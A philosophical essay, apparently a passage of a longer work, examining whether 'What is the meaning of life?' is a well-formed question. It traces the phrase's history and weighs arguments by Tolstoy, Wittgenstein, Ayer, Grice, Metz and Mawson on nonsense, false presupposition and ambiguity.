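# Is "What Is the Meaning of Life?" a Well-Formed Question?

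## The question and the doubts about it

"What is the meaning of life?" is a question about human existence as a whole: what it is for, whether it matters, or how it makes sense. The public tends to see it as the central question of philosophy, but philosophers are less sure that it can be answered as it stands. Some hold that the words do not form a question at all, and others that it assumes something false. Others think that it combines several questions or leaves out something an answer would need, and a few think that it is already clear enough. According to Erraticus' *Meaning of Life No Longer Matters to Philosophers* (2018), an essay by a philosophy teacher, professional philosophers rarely ask the question and often dismiss it as nonsense when they do.

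The dispute is about whether the question is well-formed, which means that the question, as asked, settles what would count as an answer. "What is the capital of Peru?" is well-formed even for someone who doesn't know the answer, because that person knows that the answer will name a city and knows roughly how to check it. A well-formed question can still be difficult, and people can still disagree about its answer. Doubters suspect that people who ask about the meaning of life could not say what they would accept as an answer.

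Douglas Adams popularized this suspicion in his novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, in which a computer built to answer the ultimate question of life, the universe and everything gives the answer 42. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life: Contemporary Analytic Perspectives*, the answer baffles the computer's builders because they never really knew what they were asking. Leach and Tartaglia, in *The Original Meaning of Life*, see in the joke the influence of logical positivism, a twentieth-century movement that counted a statement as meaningful only if it was true by definition or could be tested by experience. The charge that the question is nonsense draws on A. J. Ayer and, in a different way, Ludwig Wittgenstein. Frank Martela, who studies meaning in life at Aalto University in Finland, takes the joke to be that people want an answer that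 would clear everything up but already know that no such answer exists. These are separate complaints, because a question can be intelligible and still have no answer of the kind the asker hoped for.

### How people came to ask for a "meaning"

Talk of life's "meaning" is only about 250 years old, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* (2007, revised 2026). The entry relies on two histories, Landau's *Why has the question of the meaning of life arisen* (1997) and a 2022 book by Steven Cassedy, a scholar of comparative literature.

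The phrase itself is slightly younger than that. Leach and Tartaglia find its immediate forerunner, *Lebenssinn* ("life's meaning"), in Goethe's letter to Schiller of 9 July 1796. In a manuscript of 1797–98, the poet Novalis wrote that "only an artist can divine the meaning of life" (*der Sinn des Lebens*). His friend Friedrich Schlegel put the phrase into print in 1799, near the end of the novel *Lucinde*. Many readers thought *Lucinde* pornographic, and the phrase spread only after a second edition appeared in 1835. By then Thomas Carlyle, an admirer of the German Romantics, had brought it into English in *Sartor Resartus* (1833–34). A character in that novel says that necessity surrounds life, "yet is the meaning of Life itself no other than Freedom".

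Historians disagree about Schopenhauer's role in the question's history. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life: Early Continental and Analytic Perspectives* calls him the first Western philosopher to ask the question explicitly, and quotes a passage in which he does. Leach and Tartaglia say he never used the phrase. Since the encyclopedia quotes him in English, the wording may be his translator's.

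Word counts from printed books broadly support the story. The psychology paper *How Life's Meaning Became a Problem* (2026) searched Google's digitised books in American and British English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. It found almost no use of the phrase before the nineteenth century, apart from a brief German rise in the 1790s, which fits the dates of Novalis and Schlegel. The steep German rise came a century later. The paper also compiled lists of words that express dissatisfaction over purpose, value and similar needs, and in most of the languages those words rose sharply before the phrase did. People may therefore have felt the trouble before they had this name for it, though the finding depends on the quality of the lists, which the paper based on a modern theory of what people need.

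The word "meaning" first applied to language, dreams, omens and other signs. Rump, in *Review of Cassedy, What Do We Mean When We Talk About Meaning*, reports that Cassedy finds no equivalent noun in the Hebrew Bible and little sign of one in ancient Greek, whose writers had verbs for signifying but paid little attention to the thing signified. On Cassedy's account, Augustine and other Latin Christian writers took the decisive step when they treated the world as something people could read, much as they read scripture. Protestant interpreters later confined meaning to words, and the Romantics wanted to apply it to the world again. "The meaning of life" thus began as something close to a metaphor, with life as the text. The strong link with purpose came later still, which Cassedy attributes largely to English translations of Tolstoy.

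Before all this, philosophers asked about the end of man (*telos* in Greek) or the highest good (*summum bonum* in Latin). In *What “the meaning of life” replaced* (The Virtue Blog, 2017), the philosopher Joshua Hochschild describes this as the question about human life for most of Western history. Aristotle asked what the function of a human being is, as one might ask the function of a flute-player or an eye, and held that a good life consists in performing it well. Kant asked what the highest good is and answered that it is virtue together with the happiness it deserves.

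The older questions differ from the modern one in two ways. They specify the kind of thing that would answer them, an end worth pursuing for its own sake or an activity proper to human beings, whereas the word "meaning" does not. And most people who asked them assumed that such an end existed and wanted to know which it was. Martela argues that people who ask the modern question face the possibility that there is no meaning to find. The word "nihilism" acquired its modern sense, the view that life has no meaning, in 1799, the year *Lucinde* was published. The contrast is not absolute, since Ecclesiastes called everything futile more than two thousand years earlier without using a word for meaning.

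Writers disagree about what the question's history proves. Hochschild (2017), in *The invention of “the Meaning of Life”*, opens a series of posts whose overall title advises people not to ask the question, and Gardner (2024), in *The Metaphysics of Meaning*, answers him from within the tradition of Thomas Aquinas. *No Meaning for Believers?*, another reply to Hochschild, points out that Landau tells a similar history without dismissing the question. According to Bermejo Fernández-Nieto (2026), in *The Idea of Meaning in Iddo Landau*, Landau attributes the question's rise to the decline of traditional religion, individualism, competing values, faith in science, and higher expectations of what a meaningful life should be. None of those causes makes a question defective. A recent origin is only a reason to look closely at the wording, since a recent question can be well formed, as with the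 half-life of radium, which nobody could have asked for before 1898.

### Tolstoy's question

Leo Tolstoy's *A Confession* is the best-known account of a person asking the question in earnest. The crisis it describes came when Tolstoy was nearly fifty, famous, healthy and happily married. While planning the management of his estate, he would ask himself what would follow once he had 6,000 desyatinas of land in Samara (about 16,000 acres) and 300 horses. He would think about his children's education and ask what it was for. He would ask what it would matter if he became more famous than Shakespeare or Molière. At first the questions seemed childish to him, but then he found that he could not go on with anything until he had answered them, and they brought him to the verge of suicide.

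Tolstoy puts the question in three ways. He asks about results ("What will come of my whole life?"), about reasons ("Why should I live, why wish for anything, or do anything?"), and about whether his life has any meaning "that the inevitable death awaiting me does not destroy". He regards these as one question "variously expressed". A reader may doubt this, because something could come of a person's life without giving that person a reason to live it, and a reason for acting today need not survive anyone's death.

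Tolstoy looked for an answer in the sciences and found exact answers to questions he had not asked, about the chemistry of the stars and the sun's movement towards the constellation Hercules. He thought philosophers did address his question, but only restated it in a more complicated form. Later he decided that part of the fault was his own. He had asked for the meaning of his life "beyond time, cause, and space" but had looked for its meaning within them, and so his answer was "None". He compared this to solving an equation and getting 0 = 0. He concluded that the question could be answered only if it was restated to relate finite life to something infinite, and he found answers of this kind in the faith of working people.

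Someone who trusts the question can cite how firmly Tolstoy rejected replies that didn't address it. But he also spent years answering the wrong question without noticing, which a doubter can cite against it.

In *What is the meaning of life?*, a lecture given in London in 2023, the philosopher Jonathan Birch restates Tolstoy's worry more sharply. He asks what value a human life can have, given that everyone dies, every legacy eventually disappears, and the world is full of suffering. Birch compares this to scepticism about knowledge, which asks how anyone can know anything when the senses can deceive. He rejects the reply that the question is badly formed. But he specifies that value is at issue and names the facts that threaten it, which the shorter question "What is the meaning of life?" does not do, so a defence of his version is not necessarily a defence of the shorter one.

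### Life as a whole and one person's life

Tolstoy moves freely between "my life" and "life", but philosophers now separate the two. The meaning *of* life is the meaning, if any, of human life or existence as a whole. Meaning *in* life is what makes one person's life meaningful, to whatever degree it is. Someone can deny the first and affirm the second. Martela observes that many people now doubt that life as such has a purpose but find their own lives well worth living.

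Most recent work is on meaning in life. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a fair amount of agreement that such meaning comes in degrees, is good for its own sake, and differs from both happiness and moral goodness. Someone attached for life to a machine that supplied pleasant experiences might be happy, but few philosophers would give that life as an example of a meaningful one. Mittleman (2023), in *The Question of the Meaning of Life*, suggests that philosophers prefer this smaller topic because the meaning of life seems to demand a single, religion-like answer for everybody, which does not suit a secular and democratic age.

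Writers draw the boundary between the meaning of life and meaning in life slightly differently. Martela treats meaning in life as a psychological question about whether people experience their own lives as meaningful. Many philosophers would object that people can be mistaken about whether their lives are meaningful. Martela also says that the meaning of life typically requires a purpose imposed from outside, but the Stanford Encyclopedia cites several accounts of humanity's significance that do without God. A person can also ask about a single life while measuring it against the whole cosmos, as Tolstoy did. The word "nihilism" can likewise mean denying only that life as a whole has a meaning, or denying that anybody's life has any.

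### Three things "context" can mean

People often complain that the question lacks a context. Three different complaints hide in that remark, and Tolstoy's estate can serve to separate them.

Suppose Tolstoy's steward had asked what the land in Samara was for. The steward would want to know whether to plough it or graze it, and "wheat" would answer him. Tolstoy already knows about the wheat when he asks in the same words. The two cases differ in *conversational context*, which is what the asker knows, wants to know and takes for granted when asking.

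A *wider context* is a larger whole in which a thing has a place. The estate had a place in the household's economy, and the household had a place in Tolstoy's life. The Internet Encyclopedia describes much of our search for meaning as fitting things into a wider context, the way notes fit into a symphony or a detail fits into the rest of a photograph.

A *standard* is the end, standpoint or measure relative to which something is said to matter or be good. Tolstoy's land mattered a great deal by the standard of his children's inheritance, but hardly at all by the standard of what outlasts every human being. The encyclopedia's example is a scraped knee, which is serious to a four-year-old and trivial to the same person decades later.

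Having a clear conversational context, a larger whole, or a standard of judgment does not guarantee having the others. A critic may know exactly where a scene belongs in a play but have no standard for judging it, while a diner can judge a soup without placing it in any larger whole. The remedies also differ, since asking the speaker can clarify the conversational context but cannot supply a larger whole if there is none.

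### Five verdicts

Philosophers' judgements on the question fall under five verdicts, and each has a parallel in ordinary talk.

| Verdict | What it claims | Parallel | Fitting response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | The words do not combine into anything that could have an answer | "What is north of the North Pole?" | Explain what went wrong and drop the question |
| False presupposition | The question makes sense but takes something untrue for granted | "Who is the present king of France?" | Correct the assumption: "There is none" |
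| Ambiguous | The words have more than one reading | "Where is the bank?" | Find out which reading the asker has in mind, or answer each |
| Incomplete | The question needs a further detail before anything can answer it | "How far is it?" | Supply the detail: from where, and to where? |
| Complete | The question needs no repair and assumes nothing false | "What is the capital of Peru?" | Look for the answer |

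Someone who misjudges a question may dismiss it as nonsense when it is only incomplete and one more phrase would fix it. They may also search indefinitely for a missing detail when the problem is a false presupposition.

A question can be well-formed even if its presupposition is false. A direct answer gives exactly what the question asks for, whether true or false, and a presupposition is a statement that must be true for any direct answer to be true. "Louis is" would be a direct but false answer to "Who is the king of France?" "There is none" would be a corrective answer, because it denies the presupposition that France has a king. The question is well-formed because everyone can tell what a direct answer would look like. A nihilist who answers "there is none" when asked about the meaning of life may likewise think the question is perfectly clear.

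The first two verdicts are less distinct than they look in the table, because the question about the North Pole could also be said to rest on a false presupposition, that something lies north of it. The difference is that this presupposition could never be true, given what "north" means, whereas France once had a king and could have one again.

Some verdicts can also be true together. In a town with no river, "Where is the bank?" has one reading that falsely presupposes a riverbank and another that anyone local can answer. "How far is it to the summit?", asked on a plain, lacks a starting point and assumes a mountain that is not there. Similarly, someone might hold that "What is the meaning of life?" has several readings, that one of them assumes a creator who does not exist, and that another needs a standard before anyone can answer it. But no one can consistently say that the question is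 both complete and nonsense on a single reading and in a single setting. The setting matters because "How far is it?" is incomplete on a slip of paper but clear between two walkers looking up at the same peak.

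## Whether life is the kind of thing that can have a meaning

If "What is the meaning of life?" is nonsense, nobody needs to look for an answer, supply a context for it or correct what it assumes. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many analytic philosophers suspected until fairly recently that the question was nonsense. Woodard observes in *What Good is Meaning in Life* that philosophers who do not work on the topic still tend to be sceptics, and that people often say lives are not the sort of thing that can have meaning.

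### Words, signs and lives

The simplest argument for this view begins with language. Words and other signs, such as flags and traffic lights, have meanings. Neither a person's life nor human existence as a whole is a sign. If only signs have meanings, then life cannot have one, and asking for it makes no more sense than asking how much Tuesday weighs.

A recent version comes from Mountbatten-O'Malley (2022). In *Summum bonum*, Mountbatten-O'Malley calls the question "What is the meaning of beach walks?" patent nonsense, because beach walks are not the kind of thing that can have a meaning, and suggests that the same is equally obvious of life. In Mountbatten-O'Malley's view, people overlook this because "meaning" has several related uses. For example, "What is the meaning of this interruption?" demands a justification, and a therapist can ask what a particular beach walk meant to a patient.

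These examples count against the argument. An interruption is not a word or a sign, yet everyone understands the question about it. Even "What is the meaning of the beach walks?" would be a natural question for a visitor who saw a whole village walk to the shore in silence every first of May. The question sounds absurd only because ordinary beach walks give nobody a reason to ask it, which makes it incomplete rather than nonsensical.

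The philosopher H. P. Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, gave a more systematic reason to doubt that only words and signs have meanings. He distinguished natural meaning, as when spots on the skin mean measles, from nonnatural meaning, as when three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full. One test is whether what is meant can be false. A conductor can ring three times by mistake when there are seats left, but it makes no sense to say that the spots mean measles and the patient hasn't got measles. Another test is whether somebody means something by it, as the conductor does by the rings and nobody does by the spots. Grice added that some things with a natural meaning, such as a government budget that means a hard year ahead, are not even signs of what they mean.

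The premise is therefore false as it stands. But people who ask about the meaning of life are not looking for natural meaning. In this sense, the existence of human beings means that the Earth has had liquid water for a very long time. Tolstoy would have grouped that fact with the chemistry of the stars, among the exact answers to questions he had not asked.

Nonnatural meaning comes closer. Roughly, on Grice's analysis, a person means something by an act if they intend it to produce an effect in an audience partly through the audience's recognition of that intention. He compares two ways of informing a husband that another man has been too familiar with his wife. A photograph of the pair would make the husband suspicious even if he found it by accident, so the person who shows it to him does not mean anything by it in the nonnatural sense. A drawing of the same scene works only if the husband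 realises that someone is trying to tell him something.

A creator who merely left evidence of a plan would be like the person with the photograph. But if the creator made the world to tell people something, and wanted them to realise this, the creator would be like the person with the drawing, and the world would have a meaning much as a sentence does. The Latin Christian writers who treated the world as a text believed something like this. If they were wrong, their mistake was in thinking that the text has an author. So even someone who insists on the communicative sense of "meaning" should conclude that the question may have a false presupposition, not that it is nonsense.

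Few people who ask about life's meaning have the communicative sense in mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most people who ask about meaning in life presumably want to know about a kind of value. The Internet Encyclopedia quotes the *Oxford English Dictionary*, which gives "the (perceived) purpose of existence or of a person's life" as one sense of "meaning." This definition shows that people who speak of life's meaning are not misusing a word reserved for language, though it cannot prove that the phrase is coherent, since a dictionary only records how people use words.

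Woodard calls it "uncharitable literal-mindedness" to reject meaning in life just because lives do not resemble sentences. Many people judge some lives and activities to be more meaningful than others, and he thinks a sceptic needs a stronger reason to reject all these judgements, though he allows that one might exist. But his evidence concerns single lives. People can compare Einstein's life with the life of someone who only watched television, but they have nothing to compare human existence with, so ranking lives only indirectly supports asking what human existence means.

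### Whether the asker must know what an answer would be like

Someone can accept all these uses of "meaning" and still object that nobody can say what would answer the question. On this view, a sentence phrased as a question is not a real question if no possible reply would count as an answer.

The best-known source for this view is Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus*, which first appeared in 1921 and consists of numbered remarks. Remark 6.5 reads in part: "If a question can be put at all, then it can also be answered." Wittgenstein thought that nobody could put an answer about the sense of life into words. His reasons, in the remarks just before and after this one, run roughly as follows:

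1. A proposition can only state how things are in the world.
2. Everything in the world merely happens to be as it is, and could have been otherwise.
3. The sense of the world, or anything of genuine value, could not be an accident in this way, so it must lie outside the world.
4. No proposition can therefore state it.
5. If nobody can express an answer, nobody can express the question either.

Wittgenstein denies that immortality would help, because an eternal life would be just as puzzling as the present one. He also denies that science would help, writing in 6.52 that we feel the problems of life would remain untouched even if scientists had answered every possible scientific question. No question would then be left, "and just this is the answer". He adds in 6.521 that the problem of life is solved when it disappears, and suggests that this may be why people who come to see the sense of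 life after long doubt cannot say what that sense is.

Readers disagree about whether these remarks dismiss the problem or respect it. Wittgenstein writes that "the riddle does not exist", and he recommends that philosophers answer anyone who says something metaphysical by showing that some of the words have no meaning. A logical positivist could have written both remarks, but would not have added, as Wittgenstein does in 6.522, that there is indeed something inexpressible, which shows itself. In *The meaning of life*, a thesis that defends the question, Fox (2021) reads Wittgenstein as thinking the question meaningful while hoping to stop asking it one day. On this reading, the problem disappears when a person becomes absorbed in living again.

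Fox's reading is hard to reconcile with 6.5, where Wittgenstein denies that anyone can express the question. The text makes more sense if a *problem* need not be a *question*. Wittgenstein says that no question is left, but he still speaks of a problem of life and of its solution. A lonely person, for example, has a problem that no sentence would solve.

Gordon (2009) develops this idea in *The Question of the Meaning of Life: Answerable or Unanswerable?* He argues that people ask the question seriously when they have lost their sense that life is meaningful, and that the question only expresses that loss. Because it has the grammar of a question, they think they are looking for knowledge. When life feels exciting and rich again, they cannot say what its meaning is, since "meaningful" describes how life now feels to them. They can only point to the same friends and the same autumn air that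 had not moved them before.

Gordon takes the distress behind the question seriously and explains why arguments so rarely relieve it. But a sentence can express a feeling and ask for information at the same time. A father who says "Where is she?" at two in the morning is expressing fear, and he also wants to know where his daughter is. People who ask about life's meaning in distress may also be asking for information.

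Wittgenstein's argument also has a consequence that most people would reject. If propositions can state only how things happen to be, nobody can state that cruelty is wrong. He accepts this in 6.42, where he says that there can be no ethical propositions. Anyone who thinks that people can say true things about right and wrong must reject one of the argument's steps, and then the argument gives them no reason to accept its conclusion about life. Another difficulty is that Wittgenstein calls his own propositions senseless at the end of the book. According to the Wittgenstein scholar Tejedor, commentators commonly assume that Wittgenstein regarded much of the book as nonsense, whether illuminating or plain. Tejedor disputes this assumption, but if it is correct, nobody can simply use remark 6.5 as a premise.

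The positivists turned the demand for a possible answer into a general test: a statement has meaning only if it is true by definition or experience could confirm it. A. J. Ayer applied this test to religion in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). As Tartaglia explains in *Ayer and the Meaning of Life*, Ayer concluded that the theist, the atheist and the agnostic all talk nonsense about God. Statements about an ultimate meaning would fail the test too, though Ayer did not discuss them in that book. But the test is not itself true by definition, and no experience would confirm it, so it is senseless by its own standard. Ayer later said that nearly all of the book was false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, analytic philosophers took up questions about life's meaning as positivism declined.

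A milder demand, which does not depend on positivism, is only that the person asking should know what kind of answer they are looking for. Edwards (1967), in *The Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, replied that although knowing the outline of an answer may well show that a question is meaningful, not knowing it does not show that the question is meaningless. He imagined someone who asks "What is the meaning of life?" and cannot say what sort of answer would be relevant, but who later falls in love for the first time and exclaims that he now has the answer.

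Riddles support Edwards's general point. People hearing the Sphinx's riddle for the first time (what goes on four legs in the morning, two at noon and three in the evening?) may not know whether to look for an animal or a piece of furniture, but they recognise the answer, a human being, when they hear it. The riddle determines what counts as an answer even though the listener could not have described the answer beforehand.

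The lover is a less certain case because he has only his conviction, while someone who hears the answer to the Sphinx's riddle can check it against each clue. Wittgenstein could even cite the lover as someone whose problem has vanished and who mistakes the relief for an answer. Whether he has found an answer depends on what he can say next. If he says that human beings are here to love one another, he has given an answer that others can examine and dispute. If he can say only that he has stopped worrying, he may not have found an answer at all. And if he means only that his own life now has a point, he has found meaning in life, which is not obviously what he asked about.

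### Ayer on purposes that nobody chose

Ayer took up the question directly in his 1947 essay "The Claims of Philosophy", which divides philosophers into "pontiffs", who try to compete with science, and "journeymen", who clear up confusions of language. Ayer thought that the public expected both kinds to tell it the meaning of life, and that this was impossible. Tartaglia knows of no argument for stigmatising the question that is more concrete than Ayer's.

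A person has a purpose when they intend to bring something about, and what they do then has meaning for them. People naturally wonder whether life as a whole has the same kind of meaning. It might if all events were tending towards some particular end. Ayer saw no good reason to believe that they are, and he argued that such an end would not give our lives meaning even if it existed. We would not have chosen it, so it would be arbitrary from our point of view. It would explain what happens without justifying our existence. Ayer thought an explanation was only "a more general description" of how things are, but people who ask about the meaning of life want to know why things are that way.

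Ayer thought that God would make no difference. If God made human beings for a purpose, his having that purpose rather than another would be one more brute fact. If everything necessarily happens as God intends, people will serve the purpose whatever they do, so there is no point in deciding to. If they can refuse, they have no reason to go along with the purpose unless they "independently judge it to be good". Ayer concluded that the question is unanswerable, and that we should say neither that life has a meaning nor that it has none. He added that we should not be sorry, since "it is not sensible to cry for what is logically impossible".

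Ayer repeated much of this in *Partisan Review* three years later. He wrote that a life that fitted into a divine design would not be fitting into "a design of one's own choosing" (Ayer, 1950). He added, much as Wittgenstein had, that an afterlife would not help, because someone who does not find life worth living has no good reason to want more of it. On his account, religion offers people only a false assurance that their question has an answer.

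Fox objects that Ayer's argument begs the question. Ayer says that a purpose given to us would tell us only *how* things are and not *why*, but in everyday life, when we ask why someone did something, we are asking for their purpose. A man asked why he took a can of Pepsi from the fridge may reply that he was thirsty. Ayer can deny that a purpose answers "why" only because he wants a justification, and Fox finds that Ayer counts a purpose as a justification simply because we chose it ourselves. Ayer gives no independent reason to think that only we can justify our existence, and Fox sees no reason why a god could not do so.

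Fox adds that someone might object that wanting the Pepsi did not justify taking it, because it belonged to someone else. He uses the objection to show that people can differ over what counts as a justification. It also counts directly against Ayer, because the man chose his purpose freely and his action is still unjustified. Choosing a purpose is therefore not enough to justify it. Ayer's own test leads to the same conclusion, because people can ask "Why should I pursue this?" as easily about a purpose they chose last year as about one God chose for them.

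Tartaglia argues that Ayer's requirement fails to explain why anyone would ask what the meaning of life is. People ask partly to decide how to live, which assumes that they might be getting it wrong. They may choose whether to live in accordance with the meaning of life, but they do not choose what it is. Similarly, nobody can sensibly ask where the cat is while insisting that it must be wherever they choose.

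Ayer could reply that his argument does not require people who ask the question to believe already that they must choose the answer. They might want a justification from outside without realising that none is possible, just as people spent centuries trying to square the circle with ruler and compass. But mathematicians have proved that the circle cannot be squared that way, whereas Ayer supports his claim that no outside justification is possible only with the premise that Fox disputes.

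The premise seems more plausible than it is because Ayer treats choosing a purpose and judging it to be good as the same thing. A nurse can judge that her hospital's purpose is good without having chosen it, while a gambler can choose how to spend the evening without thinking it a good choice. Even if we have reason to adopt a purpose only when it is good, it does not follow that we must have invented it. Ayer could equate the two because he believed that the choice of values ultimately rests with each person, a view he expresses in Partisan Review's *Religion and the Intellectuals* (1950). People can reject this theory of value without misusing the word "meaning".

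Tartaglia also doubts that we would have to judge a god's purpose for ourselves. He imagines discovering that the gods of Olympus have always ruled us, and that they assure us our lives are going in accordance with the meaning of life. He thinks we would have reason to obey them, partly to avoid trouble and partly because we trust experts on matters we do not understand. Fear of trouble is a weak reason here, since a prisoner has the same reason to obey a guard. Trust is a better reason, since a patient can reasonably believe that a treatment is good because a doctor recommends it, and people might likewise accept a purpose as good without seeing why it is. But they would still be accepting it as good, not merely as the gods' purpose.

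Gordon reaches a dilemma much like Ayer's. He argues that if each person could simply decide what makes life meaningful, nobody would be perplexed. But he also argues that an objective meaning would be useless to people unless they could make it their own, and that they would use the values they already had to decide whether to accept it. Gordon underestimates how far a discovery can change what someone values. When Tolstoy considered the faith of working people, he came to reject much of the life that his own class led, rather than keeping only the parts of that faith that agreed with his class's values.

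Even if Ayer were right that no answer is possible, the question could still make sense. There is no largest prime, but "What is the largest prime number?" is intelligible, and a mathematician has to understand it to prove that it has no answer. Anyone who knows what "north" means can see what is wrong with "What is north of the North Pole?", but Ayer needed an argument, with premises about explanation and value, to find anything wrong with the question about life. If that argument had worked, the natural conclusion would have been that life has no meaning, which Ayer said we should not conclude.

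Ayer eventually said something close to this in his final broadcast interview, where he held that life has no meaning beyond what a person is able to give it. By then he was also willing to call himself an atheist. Tartaglia thinks Ayer should have stopped in 1947 at his first point, that there is no good reason to believe events are tending towards an end, and drawn the nihilist conclusion from that.

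The claim that has lasted from the 1947 essay is that God's purposes would be irrelevant to the meaning of life even if God existed. Tartaglia traces it in later work by Robert Nozick, Thaddeus Metz and others, and attributes its popularity to dislike of religious authority and to modern individualism. Those attitudes might explain why people believe the claim, but they do not settle whether it is true. A weaker claim, that a creator's purpose could give our lives meaning only if it were good, or good for us, is easier to defend. Chickens on a farm exist for a purpose, and nobody thinks that this alone makes their lives meaningful. The weaker claim allows that God could be relevant. It also assumes that we understand the question well enough to tell which facts would help to answer it, which we could not do if the question were nonsense.

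### When the charge still applies

None of this shows that everyone who says the words is asking a question. A man might reject any account of how life began because it is only a cause, any divine plan because it is not his, and any project of his own because it is only his. If he cannot describe anything else that would satisfy him, and would not recognise it if it came, he is not yet using the sentence to ask anything, even though the sentence makes sense. Gordon compares people who wonder about the meaning of life to the two tramps in Samuel Beckett's *Waiting for Godot*, who have no idea what will happen to them when Godot arrives. The comparison fits this man. Edwards made a related complaint about people who ask "why" of everything.

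Tolstoy, by contrast, could say why the scientists' replies failed, and he recognised a reply that he thought succeeded. The two men differ in what they would accept as an answer, but we cannot tell how from the word "meaning" alone. Someone who hears only the question cannot tell whether to offer a message, a purpose, a value or an explanation.

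## Whether it is one question or several

Philosophers who take the question seriously mostly agree that its two main words are ambiguous. "Meaning" has several ordinary senses, and "life" can stand for one person's life, for everything that exists, or for something in between. Some conclude that people who ask the question are asking several questions at once (the *amalgam view*). Others think that people who ask it want one thing, which someone could in principle give them without rewording the question (the *single-question view*).

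### The senses of "meaning" and of "life"

Robert Nozick distinguished eight senses of "meaning" in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). Joshua Seachris, who wrote the Internet Encyclopedia's entry on the subject, sorts everyday uses of the word into three groups. Some concern *sense-making*, which is a matter of how a thing fits with other things so that people can understand it. Others concern *purpose*, and the rest concern *significance*, or how much something matters. Nozick's eight senses fall into Seachris's groups roughly like this:

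| Nozick's sense | Example | Seachris's group |
|---|---|---|
| Causal connection | "Those clouds mean rain" | Sense-making |
| Reference | "*Hund* means dog" | Sense-making |
| Lesson | "What the crash of 1929 means for bankers today" | Sense-making |
| Intention or purpose | "She meant to lock the door" | Purpose |
| Importance to someone | "That watch means a lot to him" | Significance |
| Objective importance | "It was a meaningful discovery" | Significance |
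| Intrinsic importance | The importance a thing has apart from its connections to anything else | Significance |
| Total meaning | All of the above, taken together | All three |

The groups overlap. A thing's causes help explain it, but its effects can show how much it matters, so causal connection could also go under significance. The encyclopedia notes that "What is the meaning of that book?" can be a way of asking what the book is about or why somebody wrote it. Nozick's last sense belongs to no single group, because to ask for life's meaning in that sense is to ask for everything on the list.

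The encyclopedia gives five possible meanings of "life": an individual's life, humanity as a whole, all living things, the whole of space and time, and the aspects of human life that people find most weighty and puzzling. The first four differ in scope. The fifth is a selection of topics, such as love, suffering and death, and Seachris's own account depends on it.

Three groups of senses and five candidates for "life" give fifteen readings of the question.

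| "Life" | Sense-making | Purpose | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's life | How does my life hang together? | What is my life for? | Does my life matter? |
| Humanity | How do human beings fit into the world? | What are human beings for? | Does it matter that there are human beings? |
| All living things | How did there come to be living things? | What are living things for? | Does it matter that anything is alive? |
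| All of space and time | How does it all fit together? | What is it all for? | Does it matter that there is a universe? |
| The weightiest parts of human life | How do love, suffering and death fit together? | What are suffering and death for? | How much do love and suffering matter? |

Suppose someone replies "To love one another". This is a direct answer for a person who wants to know what human beings are for. It may be false, since perhaps human beings are not for anything, but it names a purpose, which is what the person asked for.

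Some people who ask about the meaning of life want to know how it all fits together. They are wondering how the universe began, how it came to contain creatures who wonder about it, and how it will end. "To love one another" doesn't answer their question, because it is about a different subject.

When the question is what living things are for, the reply again has the right form but is plainly false, because oaks and bacteria do not love anything.

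The remaining case is a widower who asks whether his life matters. He needs a yes or a no, and the answer "To love one another" sounds more like advice. He could take it as a hint that his life matters because he loved his wife for forty years. But then he has to assume that love makes a life matter, which may be what he doubts.

### The amalgam view

According to the Internet Encyclopedia, the amalgam view is the most popular one among analytic philosophers writing on the subject, and many of its supporters would drop the original wording. Hepburn (1966), in *Questions about the Meaning of Life*, suggests why. He begins with the conditions that people have thought necessary for life to have a meaning: a comprehensive divine plan, a cosmic process with a goal that people can know, the ultimate preservation of whatever is valuable, or an experience that does not end at death. These conditions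 are not equivalent, since a god could have a plan in which everyone dies permanently, and people could live forever in a universe with no goal.

Thaddeus Metz makes a more systematic argument in *The Concept of a Meaningful Life* (2001). He looks for a single idea that all theories of a meaningful life share and that theories of happiness or duty lack. He tests three candidates, and each leaves out some theory that seems to be about meaning.

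The obvious reading is that the question asks about purpose, but if it asked about God's purpose, atheists who offer theories of meaning would not be discussing the subject. Kai Nielsen suggested that people are asking which ends are worth pursuing. This leaves out those who have thought that being born into a certain family, or being chosen by God, makes a life meaningful, since nobody can pursue either as an end. They may be wrong, but they are not contradicting themselves. G. E. Moore wondered whether people are asking what use a life is, meaning how much value it adds to the universe. Moore's version does not distinguish meaning from happiness, because enjoying an ice cream also adds some value to the universe.

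Metz's next candidate, refined from Nozick, is that meaning is a connection with something valuable beyond one's animal self. This definition rules out a famous theory of Richard Taylor's. In Greek myth, the gods condemn Sisyphus to roll a stone up a hill forever. Taylor held that Sisyphus's life would be as meaningful as any if the gods also gave him an intense desire to roll stones. Satisfying that desire would not connect Sisyphus with anything beyond his animal self, yet philosophers have argued about Taylor's theory for decades as a theory of meaning.

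The last candidate is whatever deserves great pride or admiration. Metz thinks this comes closest, but someone might find life among real trees more meaningful than life among plastic copies without thinking it is something to be proud of.

He tentatively concludes that theories of meaning share only family resemblances: they overlap in various ways, but no single feature is common to all of them. The questions that connect them include how to bring purpose into a life, beyond being happy and acting rightly, and how to do something worthy of great admiration. The lack of a common feature doesn't alarm him, because nobody has found a definition of morality that covers every moral theory either, and moral philosophers have carried on without one.

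Metz's method, however, makes it likely that he will find no single definition of "meaningful life." He rejects any analysis that excludes a theory people have seriously offered as a theory of meaning, and the more theories he admits, the less they are likely to have in common. He could have decided instead that Taylor had changed the subject, but he was reluctant to call so many readers confused. His argument also covers only a small part of the grid, because he asks what makes one person's life good in a certain way and explicitly sets aside the meaning of the human race and of the universe. Even if "meaningful life" has no single definition, people who ask what human existence is for may still be asking one question.

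### Mawson on why every answer disappoints

In *Sources of Dissatisfaction with Answers to the Question of the Meaning of Life*, Mawson (2010) thinks that people who ask the question seriously ask "an assemblage of largely overlapping, but significantly different, questions at once". They want to know what consequences life has, what purposes it serves, what place it has in some larger scheme, what ideals it stands for, and what makes it worth continuing. They may ask each of these about a period of one life, a whole life, humanity, or life in general. Mawson calls this feature of the question *polyvalence*.

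Polyvalence differs from the ambiguity of "Where is the bank?", where the asker has one kind of bank in mind and a passer-by only has to find out which. On Mawson's account, a person who asks about the meaning of life has many of the readings in mind at once, so picking out one of them would not help.

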